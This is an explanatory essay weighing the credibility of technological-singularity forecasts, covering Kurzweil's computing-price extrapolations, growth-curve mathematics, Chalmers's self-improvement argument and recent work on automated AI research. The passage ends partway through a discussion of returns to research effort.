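# Is the technological singularity a credible forecast?

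## What the singularity means and what a forecast of it claims

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technical change outruns human understanding. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book predicts that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who converses with it will fail to tell it from a person, and that the singularity will follow in about 2045. Kurzweil treats the first date as the arrival of human-level AI, which can do the intellectual work people do, and derives the second largely from the falling price of computing. Critics answer that he and others have repeated such predictions for decades without new evidence and that they underestimate the technical problems. The dispute is hard to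 follow because people use "singularity" for several different events, only some of which an observer could check.

### Origin of the term

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In the preceding sentence, von Neumann worries that people may one day lose interest in science. Neither sentence mentions intelligent machines, and Ulam did not record which of the two men chose the word. Both knew that in mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had used a similar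 image in the nineteenth century. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes him on "singular points", watersheds where an imperceptible nudge determines which valley a thing rolls into and prediction becomes impossible.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, doubling the spending would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He also set a condition that later writers often omit, that the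 machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the reasoning to a text Good wrote in 1959, and notes that Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. In the more widely circulated *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and he called the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He described four possible routes to it: computers that become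 superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030, and Good had expected his machine by the end of the twentieth century.

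In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from machines surpassing people, as in Good's account, to people merging with machines. In his account, the merger eventually leaves no distinction between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality. He describes the resulting world as still human, though it goes beyond its biological roots.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

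Whether a forecast of the singularity requires something to become infinite depends on the shape of the growth. Readers often suppose that it does, because mathematicians use "singularity" for places where a formula breaks down. As an example, let x be any quantity, such as computing speed or a population, that starts at 1, and let k be a constant equal to 0.05, with time in years.

Suppose a quantity x starts at 1, and k = 0.05. In exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, so x grows by 5 per cent a year (compounded continuously) whatever its size and doubles about every 14 years. In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², so the percentage rate rises with x: 5 per cent a year when x is 1, 50 per cent when x is 10, and 100 per cent when x is 20. The first doubling takes ten years, the next five, and the next two and a half. The infinitely many doubling times add up to 20 years, at which point the formula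 gives an infinite value. Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling. If the ceiling is 10, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/10), and the percentage rate falls towards zero as x approaches 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2.7 | infinite | 2.3 |
| 40 | 7.4 | no value | 4.5 |
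| 100 | 148 | no value | 9.4 |

After ten years, the difference between the exponential and logistic curves is too small to detect given ordinary measurement error. By year 100, the exponential is about sixteen times the logistic. A forecaster who has only early data therefore needs some reason other than fit to choose between them.

Hyperbolic growth follows from ordinary assumptions. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses the equation dX/dt = gX^φ for the growth of knowledge. Growth is exponential when the exponent φ is 1, but when φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. The economist Michael Kremer derived an exponent of 2 for population by assuming that more people produce more inventions and that more inventions let the world feed more people. Economists who find infinite knowledge absurd have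 chosen equations that exclude it. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, because a hyperbolic formula may describe growth well for a long time before some factor outside the model takes over. World population growth departed from the hyperbolic pattern in the 1970s.

Kurzweil's curves are not singular in this sense, because they remain finite at every date. He claims that growth is exponential and that the growth rate itself also grows exponentially. If a quantity again starts at 1 with a growth rate of 5 per cent a year, and that rate rises by 5 per cent of itself each year, the quantity reaches about 5.6 at year 20 and about 595 at year 40. In the book he writes that growth rates "will still be finite", though so extreme that history will seem to rupture. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised the argument, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*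 that he meant the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, rather than a point of infinity.

An exponential curve seems to shoot up at the right-hand edge of a chart because of how the chart is drawn, as an essay in Veneer Magazine points out. The 5 per cent curve looks flat until about year 60 when plotted over 100 years, and until about year 160 when plotted over 200. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. An exponential trend therefore cannot give the date of a singularity by itself, and the forecaster needs a separate threshold, such as the computing power of a brain.

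### Four senses, and what would show that each had happened

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) thinks the careful accounts share a core of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But he separates the singularity of machines from the singularity of enhanced humans, and blames much of the confusion on writers who mix the two. Four senses need to be considered separately when judging a forecast.

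In the literal sense, a singularity is a quantity becoming infinite at a finite date. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves the word for this and expects the laws of physics to prevent it. Sandberg doubts that more than a handful of people find it plausible. No instrument could register an infinite value, so observers could see the prediction fail on its date but could never confirm it. They could, however, see the approach, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. They could check a forecast of shrinking doubling times at every step, and it would be remarkable even if growth stopped well short of infinity.

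In Vinge's sense, the singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He later explained, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), that he took the word from mathematics, for "a place where some regularity property is lost", and that nothing has to become infinite. The natural evidence would be forecasters with good records starting to do no better than chance while technology advanced rapidly. But a war or a financial crisis can also make forecasts fail, and nobody has specified how bad they must get to count as evidence. It is also unsettled whether superhuman minds would be incomprehensible to people, which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. Hutter imagines outsiders who at first record a fast machine society and study it in slow motion, but fall further behind until they see only an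 incomprehensible transformation of matter and no longer connect it with intelligence. Such outsiders could not confirm that they had reached the horizon. Kurzweil's detailed timetable for the decades beyond the horizon is also hard to reconcile with this sense of the word.

An intelligence explosion is easier to define than the singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. We could conclude that one had happened if AI systems outperformed the best people at intellectual work, including AI design, and if the generations of AI they designed brought larger gains, or came at shorter intervals, than human researchers had managed. If only the first condition were met, AI would be a very capable technology, but there would have been no explosion. The definition is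 still vague, especially the word "rapidly". Vinge contrasts a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, with a soft one that lasts years and whose start and end people might still dispute afterwards. But a forecast can be scored once it specifies a measure of capability and a number of months.

Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with machines, but only part of that prediction can be measured. He told the radio programme WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that the non-biological portion of human intelligence would come to predominate, and that by 2045 the intelligence of the combined human and machine civilization would have multiplied a billionfold. In the argument that AI Impacts reconstructs from his book, the threshold is a year in the 2040s whose new computing capacity is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Statisticians can estimate the computing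 capacity that factories produce in a year, but to compare it with human intelligence they also need an estimate of the brain's computing power. The estimates that Hutter cites run from 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, a tenfold gap that moves the date by only about five years if computing power doubles every 18 months. However, the world could pass the threshold without anyone having merged with a machine, and no one has a way to measure what share of a person's thinking happens outside the brain. Someone scoring Kurzweil's forecast would therefore have to score the computing, the devices inside people's heads and the rise in intelligence separately.

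"Singularity" has so many meanings that several technology executives could announce in 2026 that the singularity had already arrived, and no agreed observation could prove them right or wrong.

### What makes a forecast credible

A credible forecast names an event definite enough that a believer and a sceptic would agree afterwards on whether it happened. It also gives a date, because a forecast that something will happen "eventually" can never fail, and a probability. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, but "surprised" might mean a chance of one in five or one in fifty. A numerical probability makes the error measurable, commonly as the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90 per cent then scores an error of 0.01 if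 the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 or 0.36. A single event proves little about either forecaster, so the method behind a forecast also needs a record on earlier questions whose answers are now known.

It must also be possible for evidence to contradict the forecast. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, calls Kurzweil's larger vision, in which mind spreads through the whole universe, "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", and he is surely right. Claims about the nearer future are easier to test. In 1993 Vinge wrote that if he was wrong, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate the growing complexity of their work. In 2005 he added failing software projects and weakening demand for faster chips as further signs. Theodore Modis, who reviewed Kurzweil's book for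 a forecasting journal, proposed another test. He calculated that if the pace of change had been exponential, 2025 alone should contain more milestone events than the whole twentieth century, whereas on an S-curve the pace should already be about to fall. The test depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a milestone, but its result could count against either curve.

Forecasters reach their probabilities in two ways. Those taking the outside view start from similar cases, such as past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive or past exponential trends, and check how often they held. Forecasters can also take the inside view and start from the details of the case, such as what present AI systems can do and which technical problems remain.

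## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

Kurzweil forecasts by trend extrapolation, extending a measured historical series forward. His main series is the price-performance of computing, the calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He predicted human-level AI for 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), explained the theory in a 2001 essay, dated the singularity to 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and updated the case in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He argues that computing gets exponentially cheaper because people use each generation of tools to build a better one, and that when one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another replaces it. He therefore expects affordable hardware to match the computing power of one human brain and later of all human brains together, with software developed in time to use it.

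### Tools that build better tools

Kurzweil's argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) starts from the claim that each stage of evolution, whether of living things or technology, produces methods that speed up the next. The first cells took billions of years to appear and humanoids only millions, a pattern he also shows in a much-disputed chart of milestones. His clearest example is computer design. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while their successors used computers that worked out many details of the next generation. The argument also includes a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving computing as it becomes more useful.

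The essay contains a small mathematical model of this process. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because people use computers to learn how to build better ones. In symbols, V = aW and dW/dt = bV, where a and b are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth. He then lets N, the amount of money spent on computing, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = bNV. The percentage growth rate of W is now abN, which itself rises exponentially. He calls the result double exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay has time squared in the exponent, which is a slower kind of growth, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

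Kurzweil's model has no term for problems getting harder. A given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know, and a given amount of knowledge adds the same amount of computing power. Kurzweil calls the second assumption conservative because inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, a better type of circuit and a better processor design each raise performance by some factor. But multiplication is little help if each new factor takes far more effort to find than the last. Growth is exponential in the model if returns stay constant, and only the historical record can show whether they have.

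Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the computing speed that $1,000 bought. He found that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. His points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale.

Kurzweil thinks that most people, including experts, underestimate such trends because they assume that the pace of the last few years will continue unchanged. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics calculated that the work would take thousands of years with the equipment then available. The equipment improved exponentially, and the scientists finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule. The example supports his point, because the critics made exactly the mistake he describes. But everyone knew the size of that task in advance, and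 nobody knows how much work remains before a machine can think as well as a person.

### The succession of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that every kind of hardware reaches a limit. He calls each kind a paradigm and says its progress follows an S-curve. He counts five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 United States census, the relay machines of the Second World War, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to integrated circuits, so its end would not by itself end the longer trend.

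Kurzweil explains the shift between paradigms largely by economics. As a technology nears its limit, further gains cost more, and researchers and investors turn to alternatives that already work in some small market. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By about 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and manufacturers then used them to replace the tubes in computers. Successive S-curves, each rising higher than the last, can together look like a single exponential.

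The standard objection is that exponential growth always ends when some resource runs out, as it did when rabbits in Australia ran out of food and space. Kurzweil answers that the main resource here is knowledge, which grows with use. He agrees that physics limits computation, but thinks the limit is very high. In the 2005 book he estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10^42 calculations per second without giving off much heat, while all human brains together perform about 10^26. By these estimates, physics alone need not stop the trend within a few decades, but engineers might not find a way to build such machines, and a new technology might not be ready each time an old one reaches its limit.

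His own prediction about the next handover shows the difficulty. In 2001 he wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest and that three-dimensional molecular computing, built for instance from carbon nanotubes, would take over. But in a talk collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of his statements from 2022 to 2025, he ends the series with an Nvidia chip, which is an integrated circuit, and his 2024 book still places the transistor's successor in the future. The price of computing kept falling as he predicted, though molecular computing was not what sustained the trend. This could count in his favour, since the trend did not need the new technology. Yet all four handovers in his record took place before about 1970, and a forecast that reaches to 2045 probably needs at least one more.

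### How he reaches 2029

Kurzweil sets the hardware threshold for human-level AI at the computing power of one human brain. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares three attempts to reproduce the work of one part of the brain and scales each up to the whole brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec studied the layer of the retina that detects edges and motion. It makes about ten million detections a second, and Moravec judged from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each, or 10^9 a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, so the whole brain would need roughly 10^14 instructions a second. Lloyd Watts, who built working models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations a second. The brain regions that do this hold at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which again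 gives about 10^14 for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, scaled up to the whole brain, gave 10^15.

Kurzweil uses 10^16 to be on the safe side. All three estimates assume that a computer need only reproduce what a brain region does, without copying every neuron. He estimates that a copy detailed enough to preserve a particular person's mind would require about 10^19.

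Kurzweil thinks an error in this figure would matter little. He writes that if the true figure were a thousand times higher, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it were a billion times higher, about 21 years later. Those delays assume that computing power doubles in less than a year. If it doubles every sixteen months, the rate he gives in 2024, the same errors would delay the singularity by about 13 and 40 years.

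In 2005, Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. He thought that specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet could bring this forward to about 2020. He allowed about another decade for the software, and so expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

The software was always harder to predict a date for than the hardware. Kurzweil said in 2005 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the missing knowledge to come from reverse-engineering the brain. According to AI Impacts, he reasoned that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of scanning data were both doubling every year, and that researchers quickly turned new data into working models. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or between 30 and 100 million once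 compressed, and the genes can specify no more than that. The connections in an adult brain contain about a hundred million times more information, but they arise from a compact set of rules and from experience. He expected that by around 2030, robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain from inside its capillaries.

This was the weakest step in the 2005 version. Doubling a scan's resolution does not double a scientist's understanding, and a short genome may still be very hard to interpret because it works only inside a cell and a growing body. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen criticized the same step in 2011, and Kurzweil replied.

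In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil gives a different account of how the software will be developed. He describes a symbolic tradition in AI, in which programmers write rules, and a connectionist tradition, in which they train networks. Programmers in the symbolic tradition eventually hit what he calls a complexity ceiling, where correcting one mistake creates several others. A system of n rules has 2^n − 1 combinations that might go wrong, so ten rules give 1,023 and a hundred give more than 10^30. In the connectionist tradition, programmers build a network of simple units and show it examples. They strengthen the connections that lead to right answers, so nobody has to understand the problem well enough to write the rules.

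Frank Rosenblatt, who had built a one-layer network that recognised printed letters, told Kurzweil in 1964 that adding layers would overcome its weaknesses. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that one-layer networks could not solve certain problems. Most funding for the approach ended, and Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing his idea. Networks with many layers also needed far more computing power and data than anyone could then afford. Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power that a dollar buys increased about 2.8 billion-fold by Kurzweil's count, and these networks began to work.

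This supports his view much better than the brain-scanning argument does, because cheaper computing did turn a failed method into a successful one. It also doesn't require understanding the brain first. Kurzweil had expected progress on both routes. In his 2001 essay he already mentioned training neural networks on the world's literature, but he called copying the brain the most compelling way to get the software. If machine learning produces human-level AI by the date he predicted, that would confirm the date but not the main reason he originally gave for it.

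Kurzweil has since explained the date differently. In a Science Friday interview about the 2024 book, he said he had read 2029 off his price-performance chart as the year it would reach a trillion calculations per second, which he thought a machine needed to do what people do. The chart counts calculations per second per dollar, so a trillion there means 10^15 for $1,000. The latest machine on the chart managed 135 billion, a little under three doublings short of a trillion. At sixteen months each, those doublings would take almost four years, which fits 2029 well. But on this account the hardware arrives in 2029, whereas in 2005 he expected it around 2020, with the software to follow. He reaches the same year from two different calculations, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the date than it may seem.

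### How he reaches 2045

The second date depends on the computing power of all human brains. Kurzweil multiplies 10^16 calculations per second by ten billion people and gets 10^26. He then estimates how much new computing the world will produce in a year from annual spending on computation, which in 2005 he put at more than $10^11 and expected to reach $10^12 by 2030. At $10^12, the year's new computing would be a billion times what $1,000 buys.

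| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Annual spending on computing | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| New capacity produced in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains today | equal | a billion times greater |

By the early 2030s, then, factories would add as much computing capacity each year as all living human brains possess. Kurzweil places the singularity later, in 2045, because he thinks the events of the early 2030s will not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He says a billionfold expansion would be enough. AI Impacts rightly finds this unclear, because no part of the calculation shows that a billion is the right multiple or that a thousand would be too few. The figure makes more sense as a generous upper bound. If computing matters as much as Kurzweil believes, something drastic should have happened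 by the time there is a billion times more of it than human brains supply. On that reading, he expects a transformation by 2045, and it could come earlier.

On the website for his 2005 book, Kurzweil also gives a cause for the singularity, an intelligence explosion too fast for unenhanced people to follow. The date would then depend on how quickly machines redesign themselves, not on the billionfold figure.

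The calculation requires about thirty doublings between its two columns, from 10^17 to 10^26. If the early 2030s means 2032, they have to fit into thirteen years, at about five months each. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil has $1,000 matching a thousand brains by 2030, or 10^19, but reaching 10^26 by 2045 would still require a doubling about every eight months. Under the formula in the 2001 essay, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains in 2049. The 2045 date therefore depends on growth speeding up, because steady exponential growth at the 2005 pace would not reach 10^26 by then.

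Kurzweil used the same assumption in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). He said a visitor's phone gave a billion times more computing per dollar than the shared machine he had used as a student in the 1960s. That gain had taken roughly 40 years, and he said another billionfold gain would take only 25.

### Nanorobots and longer lives

Kurzweil also expects people to merge with machines and medicine to overcome ageing. Neither prediction follows from cheap computing, so each needs its own evidence.

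The merger requires a connection between computers and a great many neurons in a living person. In 2001 Kurzweil proposed billions of nanorobots that would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate by radio, and he expected the technology by around 2030. As evidence, he estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in length every decade. At that rate a machine one millimetre wide would become as narrow as a red blood cell, about 7 thousandths of a millimetre, in 29 years. This trend gives the date some basis, but a small part is very different from a working robot. A nanorobot would need power, steering and a way to exchange signals with neurons without harming them. Doctors would have to test it on people, and regulators would have to approve it. Measurements of calculations per dollar are not evidence of progress on any of these requirements.

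In the 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the idea but places part of the equipment outside the head. He writes that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to simulated neurons in the cloud, and he still expects nanotechnology to make the connection. PC Gamer, reporting on his interview with *The Guardian*, describes nanobots that expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

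Kurzweil's case for life extension rests on separate evidence. In the first chapter of the 2005 book, which The Kurzweil Library reproduces, he promises that people will be able to live as long as they want. In *Reinventing humanity* he treats genetics and AI as separate revolutions and expects the full effects of the genetic one by 2020. His best evidence is the price of reading a human genome, which fell by about 99.997 per cent, or more than 30,000-fold, between the 2005 book and the 2024 one. That is faster than the price of computing fell. But cheaper genome reading only makes research easier. Life extension should be measured by how long people live, or at least how slowly treated people age, and he has no exponential series for either.

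A reader can thus accept 2029 and reject the rest, and slow progress on nanorobots is no evidence against machine intelligence.

### What changed between 2005 and 2024

Kurzweil kept both dates and changed much of what lay behind them.

| | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |
| Singularity | 2045 | about 2045 |
| Doubling time of price-performance | about one year, and shrinking | about sixteen months |
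| Computing power of a brain | 10^16 per second | 10^14 per second |
| Size of the expansion by 2045 | a billion times all human intelligence | millions of times a person's own |
| Main source of the software | reverse-engineering the brain | neural networks trained on data |

The most important change is in the shape of the trend. In 2001 Kurzweil reported that his machines did not fall on a straight line on a logarithmic graph, because the growth rate itself was growing. In the *Science Friday* interview he called the line from 1939 onwards "absolutely straight" on such a graph. His other numbers fit the later description. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it had in 2005, which works out at one doubling every sixteen months. The formula in the 2001 essay implies a gain of more than 200,000 times between 2005 and 2023. Growth over that period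 was exponential, as he said it would be, but it did not accelerate as the formula required.

This hardly affects the 2029 date but is a serious problem for the original derivation of 2045. At 135 billion calculations per second for a dollar, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10^14. Reaching 10^26 from there takes about 39 doublings. At sixteen months each, that is more than fifty years, which puts the billionfold threshold in the 2070s.

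The other changes in the table make up much of the difference. The original projection was that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2025, and the real figure was some seventy times lower. If a brain needs only 10^14, however, $1,000 does buy the equivalent of one brain. Two of Kurzweil's three estimates in 2005 had already come to about 10^14, and he chose the higher figure out of caution, so he did not invent the lower one to make up the difference. The smaller expansion matters even more, because it now requires only a million times one person's brain, or 10^20 calculations per second. If the sixteen-month doubling continues to 2045, that much computing will cost about $13,000, which many people could afford. So 2045 is still a reasonable date for the hardware needed for the singularity as Kurzweil described it in 2024, but not as he described it in 2005.

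Kurzweil has kept to his forecast of 2029. He gave *Fortune* that date in 2013 when asked how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, and added that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially (O'Keefe, 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*). TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* reports that he held to the date on the Moonshots podcast, despite Elon Musk's forecast of 2026. He expected systems in 2026 to remind people of human-level AI without convincing them, and thought that agreement might come in 2027 or 2028.

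Kurzweil's definition of human-level AI has become more demanding. In 1999 and 2005 he required only that a machine pass the Turing test. He now requires a system that can do "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time", as he told the podcast network TWiT, which is a standard no human meets. In a January 2026 interview he added that the system must combine insights from different fields. The stricter test is to his credit, since it would be easier to claim that a machine had passed a conversational one.

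His standard for 2045 has moved the other way. In the same January interview, he described the singularity as people becoming a thousand times more intelligent by merging with AI, and insisted that powerful AI outside the human head would not be enough. But in the 2024 book, he predicts that the non-biological part of the mind will already reach thousands of times the capacity of the biological part in the 2030s. He may have been speaking loosely in the interview, or he may count intelligence differently from computing power. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2045 will first have to choose whether the standard is a thousandfold, millionfold or billionfold increase.

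### The premises that carry the weight

According to the critical book *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil believes that his law makes the singularity inevitable. The argument does not support a conclusion that strong, because it needs three premises, any one of which could be false even if the other two were true.

One premise is that the price of computing will keep falling exponentially. This is the premise with the best evidence, since the trend has lasted more than eighty years, through a world war and several changes of hardware. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 depends on it more than his forecast for 2029 does. On his own chart, the hardware for human-level AI in 2029 needs only about three more doublings of computing per dollar, so even a marked slowdown would delay it by just a few years. The hardware for a millionfold expansion in 2045 needs about sixteen doublings from the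 level of the 2024 book, and a billionfold expansion would also require the growth to speed up.

The forecast for 2029 therefore rests mostly on the premise that computing power yields intelligence. Kurzweil claims that once computing is cheap enough, researchers find the methods to exploit it, not that computing power is sufficient by itself. His strongest example is the revival of neural networks, one good idea that a shortage of computing held back for decades. Price trends can't establish whether the remaining obstacles are of the same kind, which requires evidence from present AI systems.

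The last premise is that greater intelligence will produce the nanorobots, the long lives and the merger. *Halfway to the Singularity* sums up Kurzweil's position as the belief that cheaper computing drives progress in all other fields. Kurzweil illustrates it with a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium. Progress might speed up that much in mathematics or chip design, where most of the work is thought and calculation. But a medical trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years however fast its designers think. They might shorten it by finding early signs that reliably predict how long people will live, though they would first have to check those signs against real lifespans. This premise has the least evidence of the three, and the parts of the forecast that most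 distinguish Kurzweil from other believers in advanced AI depend on it.

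## The argument from AI that improves AI

The second main argument for a singularity, which does not rely on a law of history, builds on Good's idea that a machine able to design machines could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers formalized the argument in 2010. Economists and AI researchers have since expressed it in equations, and much of the dispute is over the value of one number, the returns to research effort.

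### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is as intelligent as a person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His version of Good's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
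2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Defeaters are events or choices that stop intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones. Examples are a global disaster, a deliberate ban, or people not wanting to continue. Hutter, who agrees with almost everything in Chalmers's paper, thinks the last is the most likely to prevent a singularity, though still not very likely. The argument gives no date, but its conclusion follows from its premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

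The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine can design another that is 10 per cent more capable than itself. If the thesis is true, the new machine can also improve on itself by 10 per cent, and after 49 rounds the latest machine is more than a hundred times as capable as the first.

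Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He writes that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that the example comes from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and because the proportionality thesis is a claim about a rate, a single example cannot establish it.

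In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) disputes the second premise. Chalmers wrote that people who had produced AI by machine learning would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh replies that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Programs that had learned to recognise speech had not improved how they learned, and people also find it much easier to improve at one task than to become better learners in general. This described the AI of 2016 well. It fits less well now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, though writing code is not the same as discovering a better learning algorithm. Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway self-improvement would follow.

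### An automated research workforce

The most prominent recent version of the argument appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

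They concentrate on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and working methods that go into AI. A company can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The question is therefore whether AI progress could accelerate even if the stock of computing power, or compute, stayed roughly constant.

The initial workforce of AI researchers would be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one test of research skills, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the two figures gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be ten times too high or too low. AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes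 that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

The workforce would then grow as the software became more efficient, because a company can run twice as many copies of a system that needs half as much compute. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, the number of copies would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and a little over two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

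Engineers have long used computers to design better computers without causing an explosion. Chan and colleagues argue that this is because people still did much of the work, so better tools sped up only part of it. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of it.

### Returns to research effort

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy improvements run out. The returns to research effort, written r, are the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If quality doubles once, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour. If r is above 1, the added labour more than makes up for the loss of easy improvements, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1,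 it slows.

Chan and colleagues use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe growth in the whole economy. Let A be the quality of software and E the effective amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

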